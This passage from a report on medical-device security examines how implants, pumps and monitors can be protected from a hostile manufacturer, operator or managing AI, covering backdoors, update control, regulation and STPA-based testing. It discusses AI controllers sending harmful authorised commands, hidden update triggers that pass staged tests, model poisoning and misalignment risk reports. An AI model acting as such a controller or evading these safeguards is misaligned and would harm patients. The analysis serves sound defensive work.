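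By July 2024, Newag was suing SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for €1.37 million, and SPS was preparing a counterclaim (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*).

If Dragon Sector is right, most of the safeguards in the table would have made no difference, because the locks were in genuine software and took effect under certain conditions without a remote connection. Outside analysts found the locks only after the trains had stopped, and were then sued. Before paying for implants, a hospital should therefore make sure the contract gives it the right to examine the firmware.

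### Remote access to Yutong buses

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the neighbouring county of Akershus, checked two electric buses for remote access before anything had gone wrong. It tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL in a mine, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could update its bus over the mobile network, through a connection that also reached the controls for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

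Ruter reported no actual shutdown and said that nobody could drive the buses remotely, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Yutong replied that it obeys local laws and uses the buses' data only for maintenance and improvement. It later said remote intervention was technically impossible, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. The German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis objected in *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* that the two buses were not comparable. Movia, Denmark's largest transport company, stressed that the problem affects any vehicle with this kind of electronics, wherever it was built.

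In Britain, a dealer called Pelican controls updates to Yutong buses, and routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025) says they can be installed only by visiting the vehicle. A letter to a parliamentary committee, summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), also says that workshops install the updates on England's roughly 600 Yutong buses. But if the buses have a remote connection that nobody uses, updating them in person is only a procedure, which the manufacturer could abandon without physical access to the bus.

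The bus has only one path between the outside world and its critical functions, so Ruter could put its own checkpoint there. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*, updated in June 2026, says the company can now monitor and delay signals before they reach the bus. This is a better remedy than removing the SIM card, which investigators also considered. Removing it would have prevented a remote shutdown but disabled other services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. Delaying an update helps only if someone can work out what it does, and encryption might prevent that.

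Ruter first said the cameras had no internet connection, but on the June page it says they send images over the internet to the bus operators. Owners can evidently misjudge a device's connections even after a careful test, so an inventory of connections needs regular checking.

In September 2026, Movia released a review it had commissioned from the consultancy EY and said the review gave no documented reason to single out Chinese buses. Yutong got a perfect score for software updates. However, EY used questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, EconoTimes notes. A questionnaire is weak evidence when the company answering it may be the adversary. Movia now plans to tighten security anyway, according to *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026), and wants clearer contract terms on remote access and updates.

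### The Contec patient monitors

On 30 January 2025, CISA and the FDA warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor made in China that displays vital signs. In every firmware version it examined, CISA found a hidden function that could download files from a fixed internet address and run them without checking them. The monitor also sent patient data to that address, which CISA said belonged to a university with no link to Contec or any hospital.

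CISA called this a backdoor, arguing that a genuine update system would check the files and track versions. The FDA told hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks and to stop using any they needed for remote monitoring. The FDA knew of no injuries or deaths.

Claroty, a security company, examined the monitor and concluded that careless design was more likely than malice. Contec's manual listed the same address and told hospitals to assign it to the computer at their own central monitoring station. On this account, Contec had shipped the monitors with a badly chosen default address.

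Intent matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy from Contec again, but it does not change the immediate risk. Whoever controlled that address could have replaced the monitor's software and made it display false readings, and a nurse who trusted them might have given the wrong treatment. Disconnecting the monitor removes that danger whatever the intent was.

### Second Sight's retinal implants

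Patients can also be harmed when whoever controls a device's updates doesn't issue any. Second Sight, a California company, made the Argus II, an implant that gives some blind people a rough perception of light and shapes. A camera in the patient's glasses sends images to a wearable processor, which controls electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received one of the company's retinal implants.

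Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it was close to bankruptcy. In 2022 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, reported that patients could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts, and that the company had not told some of them about the problem. Second Sight replied that, because of the cuts, it could no longer provide the same level of support.

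Signed updates could make such a failure worse. If the only company with the private signing key closes, nobody else can fix the device's software, even with the source code. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by depositing the code, the tools and a share of the signing authority with an independent body. If three organisations share that authority and any two can approve an update, the remaining two could still approve a fix after one closes. The designer also has to consider who might buy the company, because a buyer could acquire authority over every implant the company ever sold.

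### The Anthropic supply-chain rulings

Two American courts have considered whether a supplier's influence over an AI model is a security risk even when nobody has shown that the supplier means harm. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, and in March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

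Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government's argument changed. Officials first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. But unrebutted evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or stop a model once the department had deployed it, or see what users typed. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to supply a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving.

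The government then focused on the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many defence suppliers could hide something in an update, and that the government had given no reason to suspect Anthropic of doing so. Lin also found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasises that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work as needed. Lin's order gives a milder account of one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the agency was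 using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem.

The appeals court did not require a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the court's test in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." CCIA warns that the ruling could penalise companies for openly stated contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

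The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. The law in the California case concerns "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case concerns "any person" who might "manipulate" it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

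A device designer can ignore motive, as the appeals court did. But excluding a company from government work is a heavy penalty and needs stronger justification than adding a limit to a pump. The California record is more useful to engineers because it describes a supplier with no remote access to its product and a buyer who tests each new version before using it. A hospital could demand the same from the company that supplies a managing AI. But the supplier would still influence the model through its training, and tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions.

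### Emergency access

A patient whose defibrillator keeps giving unnecessary shocks may arrive unconscious at a hospital with no record of the implant. The staff need access to the device within minutes. If it requires a key that only the patient's own clinic holds, this protection against attackers endangers the patient by delaying access.

Suppose that each year 1 patient in 50 needs urgent help at an unfamiliar hospital, and that the key to the implant is unavailable in 1 of every 20 such emergencies. Doctors would then be locked out of the implants of 1 patient in 1,000 each year, or 465 out of 465,000 patients. By comparison, no attack has been publicly recorded. Giving every hospital the same key would prevent most of these lockouts, but thousands of people would then hold it, and one leak would expose every implant.

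Researchers have looked for ways to admit anyone who is physically beside the patient. In zero-power schemes, like the one in the 2008 defibrillator study, the reader's radio signal supplies the energy for authentication. The implant can reject any number of requests without draining its battery, and the reader must be close enough to power it. Kasper Rasmussen and colleagues proposed measuring the distance with ultrasound in 2009. The implant sends a challenge by radio, which arrives almost instantly, and the reader answers with sound:

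distance = speed of sound × time taken to answer

Sound takes about 0.3 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres through air, and an attacker cannot speed it up. A late answer therefore means the reader is too far away.

The heartbeat can also serve as a password. In Heart-to-Heart, a 2013 design by Masoud Rostami, Ari Juels and Farinaz Koushanfar, the implant and the programmer both measure tiny variations between beats and compare their readings. A programmer normally has to touch the patient to get a good enough measurement, but Robert Seepers and colleagues later showed that a camera pointed at someone's skin can capture enough of the pulse to threaten such schemes. The schemes also work poorly for some patients, because a heart driven at a fixed rate by a pacemaker has little variation to measure.

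An operator that already has equipment near the patient, such as a phone in a pocket or a monitor beside the bed, can use it to pass many proximity tests and then relay commands from a distant server. A stronger test would require a person to do something the equipment can't, such as hold a magnet over the implant.

More recent protocols are designed to combine strong keys with an emergency mode. In 2020 Muhammad Ali Siddiqi, Christian Doerr and Christos Strydis published IMDfence, a protocol that controls who may do what, keeps evidence of who sent each command, and offers reduced functions in an emergency. It raised the implant's energy use by less than 7%, which is acceptable for many implants, although 7% of a ten-year battery is still several months. The evidence of who sent a command would help hold an operator to account, but the protocol would not block a harmful command from someone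 with permission to send it.

Patients' preferences matter too, because people may avoid or disable a protection they dislike. In 2010 Tamara Denning and colleagues interviewed 13 people with heart implants and showed them mock-ups of eight security systems. Participants disliked some designs that would have worked technically. They cared about safety, security, self-image and unwanted cultural or historical associations, which a tattooed password can easily evoke. Thirteen people cannot represent all patients, but their disagreements support offering a choice of systems.

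Separating emergency treatment from update authority removes much of the conflict. An emergency team may need to read the settings, suspend shocks or start fixed pacing, but it does not need to install firmware, raise a permanent limit or replace a key. The implant can accept a short list of emergency commands from anyone at contact distance, sounding an alarm and logging each use, while keeping strict controls on everything else. Someone standing next to the patient could misuse these commands, so each should expire after a set time.

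### Keys that must last as long as the implant

A pacemaker implanted in 2026 may still be checking signatures in 2036 with the key it received at the factory. During those years an employee may leak the matching private key, or a criminal may steal it. If the chance of this is r in any one year, the chance over T years is

1 − (1 − r)ᵀ

If a key has a 2% chance of being compromised each year, the chance over ten years is about 18%. A key that seems safe enough for a phone, which its owner replaces after a few years, may be a poor choice for an implant that stays in the body for a decade.

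The mathematics behind a key can fail as well. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme and a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had examined HAWK for two years before Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

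The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key, which is measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles the work of forging a signature, so halving a strength of 128 bits reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

The attack on HAWK shows the risk of relying on any one signature scheme for a decade, because AI can now find weaknesses that years of expert review missed. The attack put no implant or other device at risk, since nobody had deployed HAWK, and it does not break the signature schemes that devices use today.

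As a precaution, a device could let an update replace its signature scheme. Whoever can replace the scheme can also decide whose updates the device will accept, so replacing it should require physical presence and a second approver. The device could also require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break each scheme separately. One could be a hash-based signature, whose security depends only on the fingerprint function, although such signatures use more memory. A limit in a fixed circuit would hold even if both schemes failed.

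### Slow patches or fast updates

Safeguards that slow harmful updates also slow useful ones. Two years after Abbott's recall, most of its active devices still lacked the new firmware, and an outsider could have exploited the old weaknesses throughout that time. Remote updates can deliver such a fix within days.

Remote updates can also spread a mistake within minutes. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff then had to repair many of the computers by hand, and a pacemaker patient could not wait for a repair like that. Medtronic accepted slower updates in 2018, when it switched off internet downloads for the programmers that clinics use to adjust its implants.

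Releasing an update in stages is a common compromise. Suppose that a faulty update seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000. Sending it to 100,000 patients at once would harm about 100 of them. If the manufacturer starts with n patients, the chance of seeing at least one case is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a faulty update harms one patient in 1,000, the chance that it harms at least one person in the first stage of a release is 63% with 1,000 patients and 95% with 3,000. A first stage of 3,000 would harm about three people on average, and would usually reveal the fault before anyone else received the update. This depends on doctors recognising the harm and reporting it to someone who can stop the release.

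Releasing an update in stages protects well against accidents but poorly against an adversary, who can write an update that behaves normally until every device has it. Dragon Sector's account of the Newag trains describes similar software, which behaved normally until certain conditions arose. Testing the first few thousand devices would not reveal such a trigger, though an independent review of the code might.

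A designer can allow some updates to go out faster than others. Fixes to servers and phone apps can go out quickly, in stages, as long as the device enforces its own limits. New dosing software can wait for a second approver. Changes to the limits, the monitor, the fallback controller or the keys should also require someone beside the patient. If the operator may lower a limit remotely, the device needs a fixed minimum for that limit so that the operator cannot withhold treatment by lowering it too far.

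## What regulators require of devices managed by AI

Manufacturers can restrict updates and adopt the other safeguards described so far, but regulators require less. The main device-safety rules in the United States and the European Union address faults and intruders, and none expressly requires a device to protect the patient from the device's manufacturer. Some of the wording is still broad enough to cover an authorised controller, and a few recommendations would restrain one.

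Much of what manufacturers follow is advice rather than law. In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended, and a company may use another method that satisfies the law.

| Rule | Law or advice | Who has to act | Does it reach an authorised controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Law | Company applying to sell the device | Not expressly |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | Advice | The same | Partly, through safe ranges and resilience |
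| FDA closed-loop guidance, 2023 | Advice | The same | A badly designed algorithm, yes; a hostile one, only indirectly |
| Change control plan (US) | Optional, but sets the bounds for updates without a new application | Manufacturer | It restricts what the company may do, not what the device accepts |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Law | Manufacturer | Partly, through limits on what the device delivers |
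| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU) | Law, not yet in application | AI provider and the organisation using it | The AI, yes; the operator, hardly |
| Nine-agency industrial guidance, 2025 | Advice | Plant owners and operators | The AI and its supplier, yes; the operator, no |

### Section 524B

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect the following March. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA considers a device able to connect to the internet if it has Bluetooth, a USB port or a magnetic link between an implant and its programmer, even if the manufacturer never intended an internet connection. Nearly every modern pump or implant is therefore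 a cyber device.

A company applying to sell such a device has four main duties:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure"
- make updates available, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable weaknesses and as soon as possible for critical ones
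- provide a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the device's software components.

The FDA counts the manufacturer's own update servers among the "related systems". This is helpful because anyone who controls such a server has the manufacturer's authority. However, section 524B does not define "cybersecure", and a company could meet the usual meaning by keeping outsiders off the server. The law lets the government add requirements by regulation, so the FDA could probably demand protection against a hostile operator without waiting for Congress.

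Only the applicant has duties under this section, so a hospital that runs a managing AI has none unless it applies to sell a device itself. The section does not apply to a pacemaker model authorised before March 2023 until its manufacturer submits a new application, for example to change it. It also does not cover applications to run a clinical trial, including trials of experimental brain-computer interfaces. For trials, the FDA recommends a shorter set of documents and a warning about cybersecurity risks in the consent form.

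The FDA asks manufacturers to state, for each component in a device's software bill of materials, how well the supplier maintains it and when support will end. This helps with long-lived implants because a reviewer can see, for example, that a pacemaker meant to last ten years relies on a component with three years of support left. But the bill of materials identifies components without describing their behaviour, so the entry for a managing AI would be correct even if the AI had an unintended goal.

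A company can restrict update authority and still meet its duty to provide updates, because the law requires it to "make available" updates, which it can do by offering them at a clinic. A limit stored in read-only memory is harder to reconcile with the FDA's advice, because the agency lists "secure and timely updatability and patchability" among its five security objectives. A manufacturer would have to explain why that small part of the device is safer if nobody can change it.

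### The FDA's cybersecurity guidance

The FDA reissued its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing the version from June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used a procedure for minor changes. The new version mainly replaces references to the old US quality rules with references to ISO 13485, the international quality-management standard, which US rules now incorporate. A manufacturer that followed the 2025 version will probably need to revise its paperwork without redoing much engineering.

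The guidance does not discuss insiders. It defines a threat as anything that could cause harm through "unauthorized access, destruction, disclosure, modification of information, and/or denial of service". If "unauthorized" applies only to "access", a harmful change of settings is a threat whoever makes it, but if it applies to the whole list, a harmful command from the manufacturer is not a threat. Other passages support the first reading, because FDA says that cybersecurity failures can be intentional or unintentional and that a threat need not be an attack.

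Most of the recommended controls are still designed to stop senders who lack permission. For example, the FDA suggests that someone who steals a patient's login should not be able to change medication doses. But an AI that manages doses needs permission to change them. The agency also tells manufacturers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages, but it does not tell them to assume the same about their own servers.

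Three recommendations would help against an authorised controller. In the first, the FDA warns that authentication schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity", and recommends checking, where appropriate, that incoming values "fall within safe limits". This supports putting command limits in the device and applying them to every sender.

The second concerns resilience. Devices should protect critical functions "even when the device has been partially compromised", and manufacturers should specify each component's "independent ability to function" when communication fails, including for long periods. Both points support a local fallback, but the latter sets no minimum for how well a device should work on its own. A manufacturer would satisfy the wording by accurately stating that a pump stops after an hour, though a reviewer might still reject the pump as unsafe.

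The FDA also asks for a "multi-patient harm view", a diagram and explanation of how a device and its connected systems would resist an attack on many patients at once. Its example is a ward where every bedside monitor restarts at the same time and there are too few staff to watch the patients. A manufacturer could use the same document to show what would happen if a single AI sent a harmful setting to every pump it manages.

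The FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections alone among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity. A company applying to make such a change can submit a summary instead of full security documents. That is sensible for guarding against intruders, because a new dosing formula gives outsiders no new way in. When the managing AI is the threat, however, the new algorithm may be a new adversary with all the permissions of the old one. Although the FDA would still review the change for safety and effectiveness, a manufacturer worried about the AI should redo its threat model.

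### Closed-loop devices

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives advice on closed-loop devices, including automated insulin delivery, anaesthesia machines and ventilators. Parts of it may apply to pacemakers and nerve stimulators, although the FDA says implants can raise further issues, such as long-term use.

Under the guidance, manufacturers should analyse harm from too much or too little treatment, whether it happens quickly or builds up over the whole period of use. Possible causes include failed parts, lost communication, cybersecurity threats and "inappropriate control algorithm design". For a device that delivers a drug, the manufacturer should explain how the design respects the drug's labelling, including the maximum rate and the total over time. A company can therefore present its dose caps as ordinary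 safety engineering, without convincing a reviewer that the AI might be hostile.

The definition of a fallback mode is narrower, covering the mode a device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault". A managing AI that deliberately delivers a harmful dose may have no malfunction for a fault detector to find. A manufacturer can cover this case by defining faults in terms of the patient's condition. If an insulin pump treats "glucose is heading below 70 mg/dL" as a fault, it will switch to its fallback controller regardless of why the AI chose the dose.

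The FDA did not intend the document to give specific recommendations on machine learning. It advises companies that use learned controllers to discuss their design and test plan with the agency. Their applications should describe the model, its training and the patients who supplied the data. The FDA also recommends a process for noticing changes to third-party components. An AI bought from another company to manage a device is such a component, and its supplier may replace it far more often than a sensor maker changes a sensor.

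### Updating an AI within agreed bounds

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get advance approval for changes to an AI. It describes the planned changes, how the company will test them and what risks they carry. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the company can then make these changes without a new application for each one. The FDA first finalised its advice on these plans on 3 December 2024, when it widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general and added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024). The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August of that year.

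These plans let a company quickly correct an algorithm that performs badly for some patients, and reviewers have already seen how the company will check the correction. But a plan limits only what the company may lawfully install, so a pump that accepts any correctly signed update will also accept one outside the plan.

The bounds themselves need care, especially if they include a safety limit, as UpDoc's plan does with its maximum configurable dose. Suppose that a plan let each update raise a pump's maximum dose by up to 10% and set no overall ceiling. After n updates, the maximum could be

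L × 1.1ⁿ

where L is the original limit. Eight permitted updates would more than double it. A reviewer should therefore ask for a fixed ceiling on the total change, and the manufacturer should put that ceiling in the part of the pump that updates cannot replace. The device would then enforce the most important term of the plan itself.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft in early 2026. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes a 67-page document, published in January 2025, that covers risks, data and user interfaces from development through use. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its lower-priority "B-list". MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said the centre planned to issue it. Until then, the draft shows the FDA's thinking but is not settled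 policy.

### Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding law and requires protection, as far as possible, "against unauthorised access that could hamper the device from functioning as intended". That wording does not cover an authorised controller. Devices that deliver energy or a substance must also be able to prevent or indicate dangerous errors in the amount. This requirement is more useful because it applies whoever ordered the dose. The regulation also requires means to prevent the "accidental release" of dangerous levels, which again suggests a fault rather than a decision. Closed-loop treatment devices are generally in the highest risk class, so an independent body must assess them before sale.

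The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need such an assessment. A person must be able to oversee the system, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. This requirement is the most direct legal protection against a managing AI among the rules discussed here. A pacemaker's manufacturer would have to ensure that stopping the AI did not stop the pacing.

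The organisation using the AI, such as a hospital or company, appoints the person who oversees it. If that organisation is the adversary, the overseer works for the adversary. A person cannot meaningfully review 288 insulin decisions a day, so human oversight in a closed loop mostly means noticing trouble and pressing stop.

The Act's robustness duty covers errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to meet it. Its cybersecurity duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the system, which excludes the device's own manufacturer. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could matter if the operator is a state body. Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so a simple dosing algorithm may escape these duties even if it controls a patient's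 insulin just as an AI system would.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, but the high-risk duties in the EU AI Act do not yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the European Commission's original proposal, the earlier date was for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and the later one was for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most duties do not apply directly, so that similar duties could be introduced through medical device law. A manufacturer planning for August 2028 would need to check the status of that proposal.

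### Industrial systems

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its eight partner agencies is voluntary. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they tend to produce plausible but false information. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, since problems can escalate before staff notice them.

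The agencies advise plant owners to set thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a safety standard, and to keep mechanisms for reverting to conventional automation or manual operation. Manual operation depends on staff who can run the equipment by hand, and the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose those skills.

This guidance gives more weight to the risk from suppliers than the medical rules do. It notes that foreign companies may have to obey government directions that conflict with a customer's interests. It advises plant owners to negotiate contracts that let them switch off AI features, to ask whether products can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, and to send data out of the plant without giving the AI lasting access to the network inside. A hospital could ask for the same terms. But these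 measures all strengthen the plant's operator, so they don't protect people living nearby when the operator is the danger.

A US guide from April 2026 applies "zero trust" to operational technology. Under zero trust, the system checks identity and permission for each request, even from users and programs already inside the network. This would help confine a managing AI that tried to reach a server outside its role, but it would not stop a harmful command that the AI has permission to send. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, has a similar gap. It requires control systems to withstand foreseeable "malicious attempts from third parties", where the risks justify it.

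### Enforcement

The FDA's main power is to keep a device off the market. Its cybersecurity guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The agency would probably refuse to clear the software if the manufacturer could not supply adequate data. After a device is sold, its manufacturer commits a prohibited act under federal law if it fails to maintain the security processes or provide the updates that section 524B requires. Poor security instructions can also make a device's labelling unlawful.

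The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment, and it gives whistleblowers a share. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses and misrepresented the systems' security. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems. The settlement did not establish liability. A former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million.

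Sequencing machines are not implants, and a fine after the sale does not stop a harmful command from reaching a patient. But this law treats the manufacturer as the possible wrongdoer and rewards employees who report it, which the device rules don't do. It also gives written promises more force. If a company tells a government hospital in writing that none of its staff can remotely raise a pump's maximum dose, knowing this is false, it risks a claim for triple damages.

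### Does hazard analysis already cover a bad controller?

A device engineer could reasonably argue that no new rules are needed. Manufacturers already have to identify and control hazards, and an overdose is a hazard whatever caused it. A cap that stops a tenfold dose from a software bug will also stop one from a hostile AI. In Leveson's own hazard analysis method, STPA, analysts ask what happens if a controller fails to send a needed command, sends an unsafe one, sends it at the wrong time or applies it for too long. These questions apply whatever the controller's motive. A separate analysis of hostile controllers might duplicate this work and take time away from addressing the ordinary faults that have actually hurt patients.

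This is a good argument about which harms to list, but a weaker one about how to rank them. Safety analysis usually combines a harm's severity with its probability, and a hostile controller breaks the assumption that failures are independent. If a fatal overdose requires a wrong dose, a false glucose reading and a silent alarm, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance in a given year, the chance of all three is one in a billion. An AI that controls all three can cause them together, so even a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of its being hostile would make the overdose up to 10,000 times more likely than that.

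The FDA already treats outside attackers differently from random faults. It says nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data, and recommends a separate security assessment based on how easily someone could exploit a weakness. The agency notes that a rare software error may be acceptable in a safety analysis but become unacceptable if someone can trigger it continuously.

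The FDA also lets manufacturers assume the worst case instead of estimating how hard an attack would be. This is the easiest way to cover an authorised controller in an existing application. The manufacturer can keep its list of hazards and assume that the managing AI or the operator causes each one on purpose, with valid keys and at the worst moment. The probability of the command is then 1, and the hazard is under control only if a safeguard that the sender cannot change still protects the patient.

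## Testing the safeguards and taking control back from the AI

An assessor tests a safeguard by sending the device harmful commands with valid keys and measuring what reaches the patient. The tests have to continue while the device is in use, because the operator can change the managing AI at any time. If the AI becomes dangerous, someone has to take control back from it without interrupting treatment.

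### Scoring a weakness when the sender already has access

Security assessors usually rank weaknesses by how easily someone could exploit them and how much harm would follow. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has published advice on both. For *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, Chase, Coley and colleagues (2026) interviewed manufacturers, hospitals, consultants and security companies. They recommend modelling threats early in the design, using an existing MITRE playbook built around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? The paper has no scoring method, but a separate MITRE guide adapts the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to medical devices. The FDA accepted that guide in 2020 as a tool for manufacturers.

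Version 3.1 of the scoring system calculates exploitability as

exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on how close the attacker has to be, C on how complex the attack is, P on the access the attacker needs beforehand, and U on whether another person has to act. P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no prior access and 0.27 if they need an administrator's. A hypothetical flaw could let a distant sender change or stop a pump's doses. With the damage included, it scores 9.1 out of 10 (critical) if any stranger can use it and 6.5 (medium) if only an administrator can, even though the patient gets the same overdose in both cases.

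An assessor who assumes the managing AI already has access to the device can't give a hazard a lower score for being hard to exploit. All four exploitability factors effectively take their highest values for every command the AI can send, so they no longer help rank the hazards. The assessor has to rank them by the harm to the patient and by whether any safeguard is beyond the AI's reach. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, recommends writing down in advance who may accept a risk. That person should not answer to the operator.

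Chase and colleagues also explain why AI is hard to test. Many models' outputs vary, so one successful run proves little. Software guardrails around a model reduce bad behaviour but can't guarantee full control. The MITRE researchers suggest adding manual red teaming, in which experts try to make the system misbehave, because people can explore odd behaviour in ways that automated tests cannot. Cloud services are also hard to test because a manufacturer may test another company's servers only under that company's rules. Another reason to put a limit inside the pump is that an assessor can then test it as often and as harshly as necessary.

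### Unsafe control actions

Leveson's STPA method gives the assessor a list of commands to try. It identifies unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case conditions. As *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains, the analyst does not yet ask what caused the action or whether any protection against it exists. For an insulin pump, the list might start like this:

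| How the action is unsafe | Example | What should happen in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Given when not needed | A meal-sized dose while glucose is falling | The monitor blocks the dose before delivery |
| Withheld when needed | A long pause while glucose is high and rising | The fallback controller resumes a background dose |
| Wrong timing | A second correction before the first has taken effect | The cap on active insulin trims the dose |
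| Wrong duration | A temporary higher background rate left on overnight | The pump returns to the approved rate when the time runs out |

Zhou and Ahmed show how to make the contexts precise. They describe the wearer's condition by four quantities: glucose, active insulin, and how fast each is changing. They then pair combinations of these with four kinds of command. Cutting insulin is unsafe, for example, when glucose is above target and rising while active insulin is low and falling. If an assessor divides each quantity into three ranges, there are

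3⁴ × 4 = 324 cases

There are few enough individual commands to test every one, but sequences of commands are much harder to cover. If one sequence in a million gets past the safeguards, ten thousand random tests have about a 1% chance of finding such a sequence, while an adversary can search for one deliberately. The assessor should therefore search deliberately too, with the design documents and every permission the operator has, much as the physicists at Duke did when they stopped assuming that their laboratory's AI agent was honest.

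Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems, including a self-learning insulin controller under development in Canada. The step that identifies unsafe actions needed little change, but they found a cause of such actions that traditional STPA does not usually consider. Retraining, an update or wider use can change an AI's behaviour faster than anyone revises the safeguards. They also found that software meant only to advise doctors becomes a controller once a hospital requires doctors to follow the advice. An assessor should repeat the tests after every change to the AI, and should treat any recommendation that doctors must follow as a command.

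Public records suggest that many manufacturers have not got this far. Mitra and colleagues reviewed the summaries that makers of AI-enabled devices submitted to the FDA. For over 65% of the devices, the summaries either omitted how the company had assessed security or described a method the researchers considered inadequate. Companies may have done work that they left out of the public summaries, so the real situation is probably somewhat better.

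Some safeguards are risky to test in a living patient. Cardiologists used to check a newly implanted defibrillator by triggering a dangerous rhythm and letting the device end it. In 2015 Jeff Healey and colleagues reported a trial of 2,500 patients in which this routine test did not make later shocks more effective or reduce deaths from abnormal rhythms. It is sensible to test a fallback controller exhaustively on an identical device on a bench, so that the clinic only has to confirm that the patient's own device switches over and back.

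### Could testing the AI replace safeguards in the device?

Safeguards use battery power and space, so a manufacturer might prefer to leave some out and test the AI thoroughly instead. The most detailed public attempts to show that an AI is safe come from the companies that build the largest models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low, partly because the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities".

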